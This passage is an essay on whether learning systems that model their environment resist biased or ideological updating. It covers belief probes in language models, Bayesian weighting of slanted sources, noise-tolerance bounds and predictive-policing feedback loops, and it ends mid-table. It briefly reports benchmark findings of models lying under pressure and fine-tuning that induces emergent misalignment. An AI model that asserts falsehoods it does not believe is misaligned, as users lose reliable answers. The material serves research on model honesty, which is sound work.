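# Can machine learning systems that model their environment resist ideological or biased updating?

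## What it means for a learning system to hold and update beliefs

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that someone wrote. For the largest systems, most of that data comes from people, who make mistakes, leave things out and argue for their own side. A system that took everything at face value would end up with the slant of whoever supplied the most text. However, there is evidence that such systems not only store what they take in but also build an internal picture of the things the data describes. That picture might protect a system from distortion, since a false report often fits badly with the rest of what it has learned. But if the picture is already biased, it might make the distortion worse, because new reports with the same slant would seem more plausible.

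### How a learner comes to model its environment

Training is a loop in which the system makes a prediction, the training program measures how far the prediction was from what came next, and an algorithm shifts the system's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe this loop for language models, which predict text. Given the words "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a tiny one to "banana". Weights that somehow encode where cities lie predict better than weights that do not, so training favours them even though nobody teaches the model geography.

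A learner's world model is the internal structure it uses to predict what it will observe. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies the term broadly, to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. In the standard example, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then found they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. *MetaOthello* (2026) recounts that a very simple readout is enough, and that researchers can change the represented board by adding a vector to that activity.

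*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later found that the network's representation of the Othello board is fragile, especially where two different positions allow the same legal moves. Two such positions call for the same immediate prediction, so training puts less pressure on the network to distinguish them. The same reasoning applies to language models. If the text about an event would read the same whether or not the official account were true, learning to predict that text puts little pressure on a model to represent whether the account is true.

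Some kind of world model seems hard to avoid for systems that act. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can extract that model from the agent's choices, and the model must be more accurate for agents that perform better or take on more complex goals.

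The theorem concerns an agent that acts in its environment, and that condition matters. When a robot arm predicts a cup on the left and closes on empty air, the error does not depend on anyone's opinion about the cup. Similarly, a chess program that misjudges a position can lose the game. A language model in its first stage of training, however, is trained to predict the next word of a document. If the document says the cup is on the left, predicting "left" gives a low error wherever the cup actually is. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from what people wrote, so training corrects the model's errors about the world only to the extent that people noticed the truth and wrote it down.

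In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by animism, and one trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might reason in theistic terms. People got past each stage by running experiments. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that predict the consequences of their own actions and revise their world model whenever those predictions fail. The line between learning from human testimony and learning from experience is blurrier than this contrast suggests. A language model gets evidence beyond testimony when it runs its own code and the code crashes. Direct experience can also mislead, since a robot with a badly calibrated camera receives the same false information every day.

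### Where updating happens

An update is a change in belief caused by data. In a language model, updates can happen at four points. The example for all four is a hypothetical factory on a river, whose owner insists that the water is clean.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. If that text holds a hundred of the company's press releases for every independent water test, the model learns from that mixture. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of text, such as the company's customer-service transcripts, all of which describe the water as safe. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn high scores. In its common form, people rate the answers, and if they prefer reassuring ones, the model will produce more of them, even though it has trained on no new documents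 about the river. The last point is context, the text of the current conversation. If a user pastes in a press release and asks whether to swim, the model's weights don't change, and a new conversation starts without the press release.

A language model's beliefs can depend partly on its weights and partly on a single conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers was due to which piece of reasoning preceded them.

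### When to speak of belief, and how to measure it

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts words. They argue that this confuses what a system was optimised for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Still, representing a claim is not enough for belief. A model writing a detective story has to represent who the killer is, even though the story is fiction. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the difference is that truth is the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective.

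Most empirical work uses a practical criterion. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, similarly define belief as a disposition to reason and act as if a proposition were true, which may come in degrees. They accept the term "belief-like states" for readers who object to "belief". Their definition covers systems that produce no language, such as COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours and a 3 to a white man with two armed robberies on his record.

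Smolin and Wilder turned the practical criterion into a test. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three settings, which were screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Weak models did much worse. If each answer were a separate reaction to the wording of its prompt, one number could not predict the others this well. The test covers only yes-or-no unknowns and single decisions, but within that range it is useful to describe models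 as having beliefs.

A belief in this sense differs from an assertion, which is what a system says on a given occasion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the factual answer it gives when it isn't pressured to say otherwise, provided the answer stays the same across related questions. The benchmark gives a model a task with a motive to lie, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms and compares the answers. Among prominent models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models with more training compute had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest.

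Smith and colleagues doubt that all of these were lies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent, answered with stage directions about its posture and voice, which looks like fiction writing. They also found that a prompt can change the belief itself. Gemini was very hard to dissuade when told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, but did not persist in the same way when told to pretend to be Qwen. Whether or not the answers were lies, studies of bias need to distinguish what a chatbot says from what it believes, because it may recite a party line on instruction without having updated, or decline to recite one it absorbed long ago.

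Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model believes a claim. They can ask it, either directly or while challenging its answers. They can give it a task that doesn't mention the claim but whose answer depends on it. Or they can use statements already known to be true or false to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activations.

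*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used all three on models playing historical figures. Fine-tuning made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character in 98 percent of checks. Yet falsehoods from the character's era, such as the claim that an ether carries light, moved by only 0.05 on a probe scale that runs from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones. When challenged, the model defended such claims 14 percent of the time. By contrast, fine-tuning that induces "emergent misalignment" (broadly malicious behaviour that spreads from narrow training) moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The resulting model defended false claims in 56 percent of trials and reasoned from them in 82 percent.

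This result is convincing because the instruments agree, and each is unreliable alone. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one probe's accuracy fell from over 80 percent on common facts to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included sentences with "not" in them. They want a belief readout to be accurate on settled facts, coherent across rephrasings and uniform across subjects, and they want evidence that the model uses the representation in producing its output. Probe readings can also change with context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Google's Gemma 3 model. Their readout of "factuality" inverted for questions on that topic but stayed roughly the same for basic science. The probe alone cannot show whether the model had changed its belief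 or taken up a role. Studies that implant false facts combine several such tests under the name "belief depth".

### Undistorted updating

To call an update distorted one needs a standard for the undistorted kind. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

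What counts is how much more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose a learner gives a 30 percent probability to the river being polluted, and an independent laboratory then reports clean water. The laboratory reports "clean" for 90 percent of clean rivers and, by mistake, for 20 percent of polluted ones. The probability of pollution falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7} \approx 0.09.$$

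If the report instead comes from the company, which always says "clean" when the water is clean and says it 95 percent of the time when it is not, the same calculation gives 0.285 / 0.985, or about a 29 percent probability that the water is not clean. The learner should hardly change its belief, even though it has heard the same word.

A learner that mistook the company for a laboratory would drop to 9 percent as well. If it also counted ten copies of one press release as ten independent tests, it would put the chance of pollution at about one in eight million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 20 percent figure is wrong because the learner misunderstands how its sources behave, and applying Bayes' rule cannot fix that. A world model offers little protection here if it covers the river but not how companies report on it.

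### Kinds of distortion

"Bias" also has a neutral meaning in machine learning, the tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others, which any system needs to generalise from examples. More data affects the harmful kinds differently. Random error, such as a laboratory occasionally swapping two labels, tends to cancel out as samples accumulate. One-sided error persists, so if the meter always reads low, a thousand readings make the learner more confident of the wrong value. Selective omission is harder to catch because every statement can pass a fact-check, as when the company publishes accurate measurements but only from days when the factory was shut. The MASK benchmark scores only explicit falsehoods, not omissions.

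Those three faults lie in the data, whereas ideological updating is a fault of the learner, which weighs evidence by which side the conclusion favours. One way to test for it is to present the same study twice, with its conclusion reversed the second time, and see whether the learner gives it a different weight. For the test to be fair, the learner must have found both conclusions equally plausible beforehand, because a difference in plausibility can justify a difference in weight. For example, a learner with good grounds for thinking the river clean may reasonably attribute one test showing extreme pollution to a faulty instrument.

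All of this assumes that the question has a true answer. Whether the river contains mercury is a factual question, but whether the town should accept some mercury for the sake of jobs depends on values, so no measurement can show how far an answer is from the truth. Ren and colleagues exclude subjective and widely debated questions from their tests, and Herrmann and Levinstein rule out test sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Researchers can still test coherence on value questions, for example by checking whether a model applies the same principle to both parties. But calling a shift on a value question a distortion requires a further standard, and people disagree about that standard too.

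### What resistance means

A system resists distorted updating when it discounts bad evidence but still updates on good evidence. In the river example, such a system lowers its estimate from 30 percent to about 9 after hearing from the laboratory, but stays near 29 after hearing from the company. A system that stays at 30 in both cases ignores good evidence as well as bad, so it will keep whatever errors it started with.

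Tests that only apply pressure to a belief cannot show whether the system is right to keep it. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure how often a belief survives when a probe reads it alongside other claims the model does not reject. Beliefs of equal strength differed on this measure, and in 83 percent of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable ones changed more when a user kept challenging them. The measure therefore helps predict which beliefs will change, but it does not show which ones should, because a false belief can score as high as a true one.

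*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rarely corrected persistent errors when simply asked to reconsider, but often adopted answers the user supplied, whether right or wrong. Of 81 wrong answers that had survived one request to reconsider, the model corrected two after further requests and none in a fresh conversation. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the phrasing. But it also abandoned many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. Experiments therefore need to present both accurate and misleading evidence. Some score source discernment (updating more on reliable sources than on unreliable ones) or truth discernment (updating more on claims that bring the model closer to the truth).

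## What theory says about learning from biased sources

The best theoretical reason to expect resistance is that facts are connected. If a river is polluted with mercury, its fish contain mercury too, some of the people who eat them fall ill, and a laboratory downstream gets odd readings. Anyone who wants to convince a learner that the water is clean has to explain away each of these facts, and each explanation is a new claim with its own consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, makes this argument in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), using the example of someone who lies to a geologist about where a pebble came from. The liar doesn't know what a geologist can learn from a pebble, and so can't know what else they would have to lie about.

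Probability theory lets us calculate how much a false belief worsens a learner's predictions. Suppose a learner meets six independent clues, each three times as likely if a river is polluted as if it is clean. Each is weak evidence alone, but together they favour pollution by $3^6$, or 729 to 1. If the river is polluted, a learner that still believed it was clean would give each new clue of this kind only a third of the correct probability. For a language model, that adds about 1.6 bits per clue to the training loss, so training pushes against the false belief.

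Arithmetic is an extreme case because everything in it is connected. Yudkowsky has asked why it would be hard to build a capable AI that believed 222 + 222 = 555. Since 222 is 111 + 111, four 111s would have to equal 555 as well as 444. If 555 = 444, subtracting 444 from both sides gives 111 = 0. A learner that kept following the rules could prove any two numbers equal, and its arithmetic would be useless for counting.

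A learner trained to say that 222 + 222 = 555 can isolate the falsehood from the rest of its arithmetic, with separate exceptions for the digits, for "two hundred and twenty-two", and for the apples that Alice and Bob hold between them. Or it can keep correct arithmetic for its own calculations and learn to answer "555" only to that one question, asserting the falsehood without believing it. Yudkowsky accepts that a designer with enough understanding could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He claims only that ordinary training would not produce one by default.

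If this is right, learners that know more should be better at resisting biased updating. A claim that looks arbitrary to a learner that knows little may conflict with many things that a better-informed learner knows.

### Where the connections run out

Yudkowsky grants that many links are too weak to use. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon with an acceleration of about $4.5 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared, but no astronomer could tell from looking at the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. In a companion essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he imagines passing off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble, but adds a correction from a geologist who had read the essay. The lie would have worked, because most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

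Many politically important claims have few consequences that a learner could observe. For example, what the factory's owner privately intended in a meeting thirty years ago may matter a great deal to a court, but it hardly affects what a model has to predict. The differences between the Othello positions that allow the same moves are similar in this respect.

Other claims have many consequences that nobody checks. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first essay objected that people rarely bother to sort out even blatant lies. The problem is worse for a language model, because the text it learns from won't show that a fish was poisoned if no one tested it, and on some subjects the people who wrote the text are themselves biased.

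The most serious gap concerns false systems that are internally consistent. Yudkowsky's *Dark Side Epistemology* describes how protecting one falsehood requires more and more others. To argue that humans were intelligently designed, a creationist would have to misdescribe the retina, the brain and the proteins in every cell. Most creationists find it easier to misstate the theory of evolution, which leads them to misstate what scientists mean by "theory". But a learner trained on the resulting literature doesn't have to invent these further falsehoods, because its writers have already made the claimed facts, general laws and standards of evidence fit one another.

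Checking for coherence can expose an isolated falsehood, but it cannot choose between two systems that are equally coherent. In an atlas printed in mirror image, for example, every distance, border and travel time agrees with every other, so comparing its pages will never expose the error. A reader has to compare the atlas with something outside it, such as where the sun rises. Researchers can test this prediction about coherence by training models from scratch on errors that all follow one rule.

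### Working out how far to trust a source

A learner can also model the people who make the claims. Suppose five reporters each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right, err independently, and all say that a river is polluted. Each report multiplies the odds of pollution by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Five reports multiply them by $4^5$, or 1,024, so a learner that began with even odds should end up 99.9 percent sure. If four of the reporters instead copied the fifth, their reports add no evidence, so the odds are only 4 to 1 and the learner should be 80 percent sure.

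Even a mild suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that all five reports have one origin. The odds become

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8^5}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5} \approx 18.$$

Five independent reporters who are each right 80 percent of the time would almost never all be wrong, but five copies of one such reporter would all be wrong 20 percent of the time. When all five agree, the small chance of copying therefore accounts for nearly all of the remaining doubt. A learner can look for copying by checking how often the reporters have agreed in the past. Two independent reporters would agree on 68 percent of questions, with both right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, while copies would agree on every question.

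The kind of mistake a source makes matters as much as how often it makes one. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write out what Bayes' rule requires when a source proposes an answer $v$ and the learner compares it with a rival answer $y$. The log-odds of $v$ against $y$ should rise by

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} \;-\; \log \nu(v \mid y),$$

where $r$ is the probability that the source is right, and $\nu(v \mid y)$ is the share of its mistakes that land on $v$ when the truth is $y$. Take a question with ten possible answers and a source that is right 80 percent of the time. If its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong answers, whatever it proposes gains 36 to 1 over each rival. If all its mistakes land on one answer that suits it, that answer gains only 4 to 1. Any other answer it gives must be true, since the source never errs in that direction. This is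 why a company's admission that it polluted a river is so convincing, while its denial is worth almost nothing. A learner that knows the direction of a slant can still learn a good deal from a slanted source.

### Why the learner needs an anchor

All of these calculations assume that the learner knows how reliable its sources are. It could try to estimate their reliability from the reports. Two equally good, independent reporters who are right with probability $r$ agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, so a learner that observes 68 percent agreement can solve for $r$. The equation has two solutions, 0.8 and 0.2, because reporters who are wrong 80 percent of the time agree as often as reporters who are right 80 percent of the time.

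For any account on which a claim is true and its source honest, there is a mirror-image account on which the claim is false and the source systematically lies. Both accounts give the same probability to every possible report, so no number of further reports can change the learner's starting odds between them. Adding more sources does not help, because the reliability of each new source is also unknown.

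To judge a set of reports, the learner needs an assumption or information that doesn't depend on them. The simplest assumption is that most sources are right more often than they are wrong. This is reasonable for train times and boiling points, but it fails on any subject where one side wrote most of the text. The learner can also use questions to which it already has the answers. It can score a company's accuracy on those questions and use the score to weigh the company's claims about mercury in a river. That works only if the company is as honest about mercury as about everything else, and a clever propagandist would take care to be accurate wherever readers can check.

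In *What is Evidence?*, Yudkowsky argues that a way of thinking deserves trust if it would lead to the belief that snow is white only if snow is white. If a learner would have reached the same belief about the river no matter what was in the water, it has no evidence about the river, however much text it has read.

A learner's own experience can serve as the anchor. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs while watching an expert who already knows the best one. The learner sees the expert's results, but not which action produced them. At each step it updates on either its own result or the expert's, choosing whichever it expects to be more informative about the best action. If it sees the expert's results in advance, it can rule out any hypothesis about the payoffs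 under which the best action could not have produced those results. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this lowers the upper bound on the learner's expected losses.

Sometimes, though, the expert's results rule out nothing. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the learner does not know which is which. The expert always plays the better machine, so it wins 80 percent of the time whether that machine is on the left or the right. A thousand of the expert's results therefore leave the learner at even odds, while one win of its own on the left machine makes the odds 4 to 1 that the left machine is the better one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also propose ways for the learner to infer when the expert is incompetent or compromised. The learner can do this because, unlike a language model predicting a fixed collection of documents, it receives results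 of its own.

A label on a message cannot serve as an anchor if anyone can write the label. Kawada and Kellis show that when the same text could have come from either of two origins, a reader cannot tell from the text alone which one it came from. If a learner gives extra weight to messages headed "laboratory result", anyone can get that weight by typing the heading. Kawada and Kellis propose a cryptographic tag, which software outside the text checks against a key that the forger does not have. The tag establishes where a message came from, but an authentic message can still be wrong.

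### When every report is true

The effect of selective omission is easy to calculate for a coin. If a reporter announces every head from a fair coin but only half of the tails, a learner will hear of about 50 heads and 25 tails in every 100 flips. A learner that takes these announcements for the complete record will estimate the chance of heads at about 2/3.

More data makes this worse. After 100 announcements, the learner's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.047, which doesn't rule out a fair coin. After 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.0047, and the true value is 35 standard deviations from the estimate.

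A learner that knows how the reporter behaves has no such trouble. If the reporter announces a fraction $q$ of the tails, and a fraction $f$ of the announcements are heads, then the coin's true chance of heads is

$$p = \frac{fq}{1 - f + fq}.$$

With $f = 2/3$ and $q = 1/2$, this gives 1/2, as it should. But if the learner does not know $q$, the same announcements fit a coin that lands heads 2/3 of the time with nothing left out, a fair coin with half the tails left out, or a coin that lands heads 1/3 of the time with three-quarters of the tails left out. More announcements make the estimate of $f$ more precise but do not help the learner choose among these possibilities. The learner can conclude only that $p$ lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3, which at least keeps it from becoming certain of a wrong value.

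A count of the flips would settle the question. If the learner knows that the source always announces heads and that it announced 750 of 1,000 flips, the other 250 must be tails. Similarly, a company's accurate readings from selected days are far less misleading once the reader knows how many days it sampled. A world model helps with selective reporting to the extent that it covers what should have appeared in the data but didn't.

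The learner that takes the announcements at face value suffers from misspecification: its assumptions about how the data arose leave out the way they really arose. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved what happens to Bayesian learners in this position. Under fairly general conditions, as data accumulate, the learner's probability concentrates on whichever of its hypotheses comes closest to the process that produces the data. Closeness here means the smallest average value of

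$$\log \frac{P_{\text{true}}(x)}{P_{\text{hypothesis}}(x)},$$

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closest hypothesis can be badly wrong about the world, and nothing in the updating reveals this. For the coin, the hypothesis "heads 2/3 of the time" predicts the announcements perfectly. The divergence is zero, so no test of how well the hypothesis fits the announcements could raise an alarm.

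When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose a learner sees every flip of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time or three-quarters of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of three-quarters, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is ordinary, and it gives the learner odds of $3^{100}$ to 1 for one of the two wrong answers. With more flips the surplus can reverse, and the learner becomes just as sure of the other.

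### The limit when errors can take any form

Selective reporting is a regular process, so a learner could model it if its hypotheses included it. Computer scientists have also studied what a learner can guarantee when it can assume nothing about the errors. They mostly use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate on further examples of the same kind is below some target $\varepsilon$.

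Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, add an adversary. With probability $\eta$, independently for each example, the adversary supplies anything it likes; otherwise the example is genuine. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state, but it cannot choose which examples it controls. The learner must succeed whatever the correct rule is and however the genuine examples are distributed.

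Under these assumptions there is a floor that no quantity of data can lower. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) states it as a well-known fact that no learner can reach error $\varepsilon$ on any nontrivial problem if $\eta \geq \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rearranged, this means that no learner can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

When 1 percent of the examples are corrupt, the floor on the error rate is just over 1 percent. The floor rises to 11 percent when a tenth are corrupt and to 50 percent when a third are, which is the error rate of a coin toss on yes-or-no questions.

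The reason is the mirror-image problem again. Suppose a tenth of the examples are corrupt, and a ninth of all rivers are below tanneries and indistinguishable to the learner. Genuine examples of tannery rivers then make up 0.9 × 1/9, or 10 percent, of the data. The adversary uses its own 10 percent to add tannery rivers with the opposite label. The data now label tannery rivers "polluted" and "clean" equally often, and would look the same if the true and false labels were swapped. Whichever label the learner chooses, it will be wrong about every tannery river, or 11 percent of all rivers, in one of these two situations.

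Random mistakes don't have this effect. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any accuracy despite randomly flipped labels, as long as the flipping rate stays some fixed amount below one half. If each label has an independent 40 percent chance of being flipped, about 600 of 1,000 tannery rivers will still have the right label, and the chance that most labels are wrong is less than one in a billion.

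An adversary that can choose which examples to corrupt does more damage. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty and colleagues (2002) let the adversary inspect the genuine examples before choosing which to replace, so it can both add false examples and remove genuine ones. The error floor rises to $2\eta$, or 20 percent when a tenth of the examples are corrupt. They also show that, for a broad range of problems, a learner can get close to that floor with a reasonable number of examples, although the computation may be slow. Kearns and Li prove that, for some problems, a learner can tolerate more corruption when it sees both positive and negative examples than when it sees only one type.

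These floors describe the worst case, and real sources are rarely that bad. A partisan newspaper does not know the learner's internal state, and its errors have a direction that the learner might discover. The model also assumes that the learner cannot tell which examples the adversary supplied, whereas a learner that can see who wrote each example can discount some authors more than others. A guarantee that fails in the worst case may therefore still hold when the source is an ordinary propagandist.

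The figures also understate the risk of error on particular subjects. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic results concern an adversary who wants to raise the overall error rate, not one who wants particular questions answered wrongly. An ideological source is usually closer to the second kind, because it cares about only a few subjects. If false documents make up 0.1% of the training data, the floor on overall error is about 0.1%. But if those documents all concern one massacre or one election, they may be most of what the learner ever reads about it.

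### Learners whose choices select their data

A learner can also bias its data through its own actions. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime where they patrol, the department adds what they find to the records, and the software uses the records to plan the next patrols.

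Their simplest model has two districts, A and B, and a single officer. An urn of balls, red for A and black for B, represents the department's records. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. All reports are honest, and the officer finds crime in each district at its true rate.

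Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. The department wants to divide its patrols in proportion to crime, so B should get 11 of every 21, or 52.4 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all of them. In their urn model, the number of new balls for a district depends on its crime rate multiplied by its present share of the urn. Each district's count therefore grows in proportion to its size, and B's grows at a slightly higher rate. The shift is slow because the crime rates are so close. By the time A's count has grown a thousandfold, B's has grown roughly two-thousandfold. Nothing corrects the imbalance, because the department learns less about crime in A as it sends fewer patrols there.

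The learner also fails when crime rates are equal. The share of each colour then settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The software will treat that split as a fact about crime, although it depends only on the starting belief and luck.

Ensign and colleagues ran a version of the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and used past incidents there as the starting balls. Of the patrols divided between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first area should have received 56.7 percent, but its share in the simulation drifted to 100 percent.

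Reports from residents help because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the two-district example, if reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report at the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' equation gives B 53.6 percent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4. This removes the runaway feedback but leaves a small error, which grows with the difference between the districts' crime rates.

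Their correction removes the error altogether. If police spend 90 percent of their days in A, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. Crimes in A then count at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 and crimes in B at 0.1 × 0.9, so the two rates are equal. The problem is the same as with the biased coin, except that this learner knows its own omission rate because it chose the patrols. When the researchers filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial system, in this way, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio.

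The correction assumes that crimes are discovered at the same rate everywhere once an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence against this assumption and say their solution might stop working if it is false. If officers record a type of crime in one district but overlook it in another, crimes will be missing from the data at an unknown rate that the learner did not set.

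Lenders and employers have the same difficulty. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it wrongly believes that a group of applicants would default, more lending experience won't correct the belief, because the bank keeps refusing the people whose repayments would disprove it. The learner therefore needs to model how its own decisions filter what it sees, as well as how borrowers behave. Training by reward raises a related worry, because a model is scored mostly on the outputs it already favours.

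### When a source is worth consulting

It is tempting to think that a learner could protect itself by rating its sources and consulting only those above some fixed standard. Kawada and Kellis prove that no such standard is right for every learner. Let $G$ be the learner's accuracy on some kind of question when it works alone, $P^+$ its accuracy after a source suggests a correct answer, and $P^-$ its accuracy after a source suggests a wrong one. If correct suggestions leave it more accurate than wrong ones do, consulting the source improves its accuracy exactly when the source's reliability $r$ exceeds

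$$\bar r = \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}.$$

The formula follows from setting the learner's accuracy with the source, $rP^+ + (1-r)P^-$, equal to its accuracy without the source. Some invented figures illustrate how much the threshold can vary between two learners that consult the same source, which is right 70 percent of the time.

| | Weak learner | Strong learner |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone ($G$) | 40% | 90% |
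| After a correct suggestion ($P^+$) | 90% | 98% |
| After a wrong suggestion ($P^-$) | 10% | 50% |
| Reliability the source needs ($\bar r$) | 37.5% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy with the 70% source | 66% | 83.6% |

Consulting the source raises the weak learner's accuracy from 40 to 66 percent but lowers the strong learner's from 90 to 83.6 percent. The strong learner is already usually right, so wrong suggestions can hurt it more than correct ones can help. The same applies to a single learner that is strong on some subjects and weak on others. If the source's reliability falls between the thresholds for two of those subjects, always consulting it and never consulting it each lose accuracy on one of them.

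The theorem assumes that the learner responds to a suggestion in the same way however reliable the source is. A perfect Bayesian reasoner that knew the source's reliability would never expect to do worse by listening to it, because it could weight the suggestions accordingly. The harm in the table comes from a learner that gives wrong suggestions too much weight.

The harm a source does also depends on which mistakes it makes. Kawada and Kellis use the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. A quick check of the last digit catches a calculator that reports 138 but not one that reports 137, which may also be a mistake the learner was already inclined to make. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and the learner accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers it already finds plausible but only 20 percent of the others. The learner then accepts a false answer on 8 percent of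 questions from a source whose mistakes match its own leanings, compared with 2 percent from a source whose mistakes do not. A learner with a slanted world model is therefore most easily misled by sources that share its slant.

To apply the threshold, a learner needs an estimate of its own accuracy on the subject. If training has biased its beliefs about that subject, it will tend to overestimate its accuracy and set the threshold too high for the sources that could correct it. It can measure its accuracy only against answers it has independent reason to trust.

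## Models trained from scratch on mixed true and false text

When a commercial chatbot rejects a false claim, it is hard to know why. Its training text may have contained more true statements than false ones on that subject, or the company may have corrected it afterwards. Training a new model from scratch can rule out both explanations, because the experimenter writes or chooses every document and can make true and false text equally common. Any preference for the truth must then come from the learning process. However, such models are small, and their training text is usually artificial.

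### Random errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) used this design to compare random errors with coherent ones. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each worked through step by step twice, once correctly and once wrongly. In one version, the errors are random, so a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

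Drawing on data compression, Krestnikov expected training to favour correct answers over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, and a single false rule takes up little room, whereas the model has to memorise unrelated errors one by one.

The usual way to measure such a preference is to take the correct answer and one wrong answer and see which the model finds more probable. This can be misleading. Suppose an error can take ten forms, and a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text, putting half its probability on the correct answer and 5 percent on each wrong one. The correct answer will win every comparison by 50 to 5, although the model gives correct answers no more probability than wrong ones overall. Krestnikov instead counts every false answer that the program generating the errors could have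 produced. If the model gives the correct answer probability $p$ and the $n$ false answers probabilities $q_1$ to $q_n$, the correct answer's share is

$$\frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}.$$

The model in the example gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent, which correctly indicates no preference.

Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at four sizes. Size here means the number of parameters, or weights. The correct answer received these shares of the probability:

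| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
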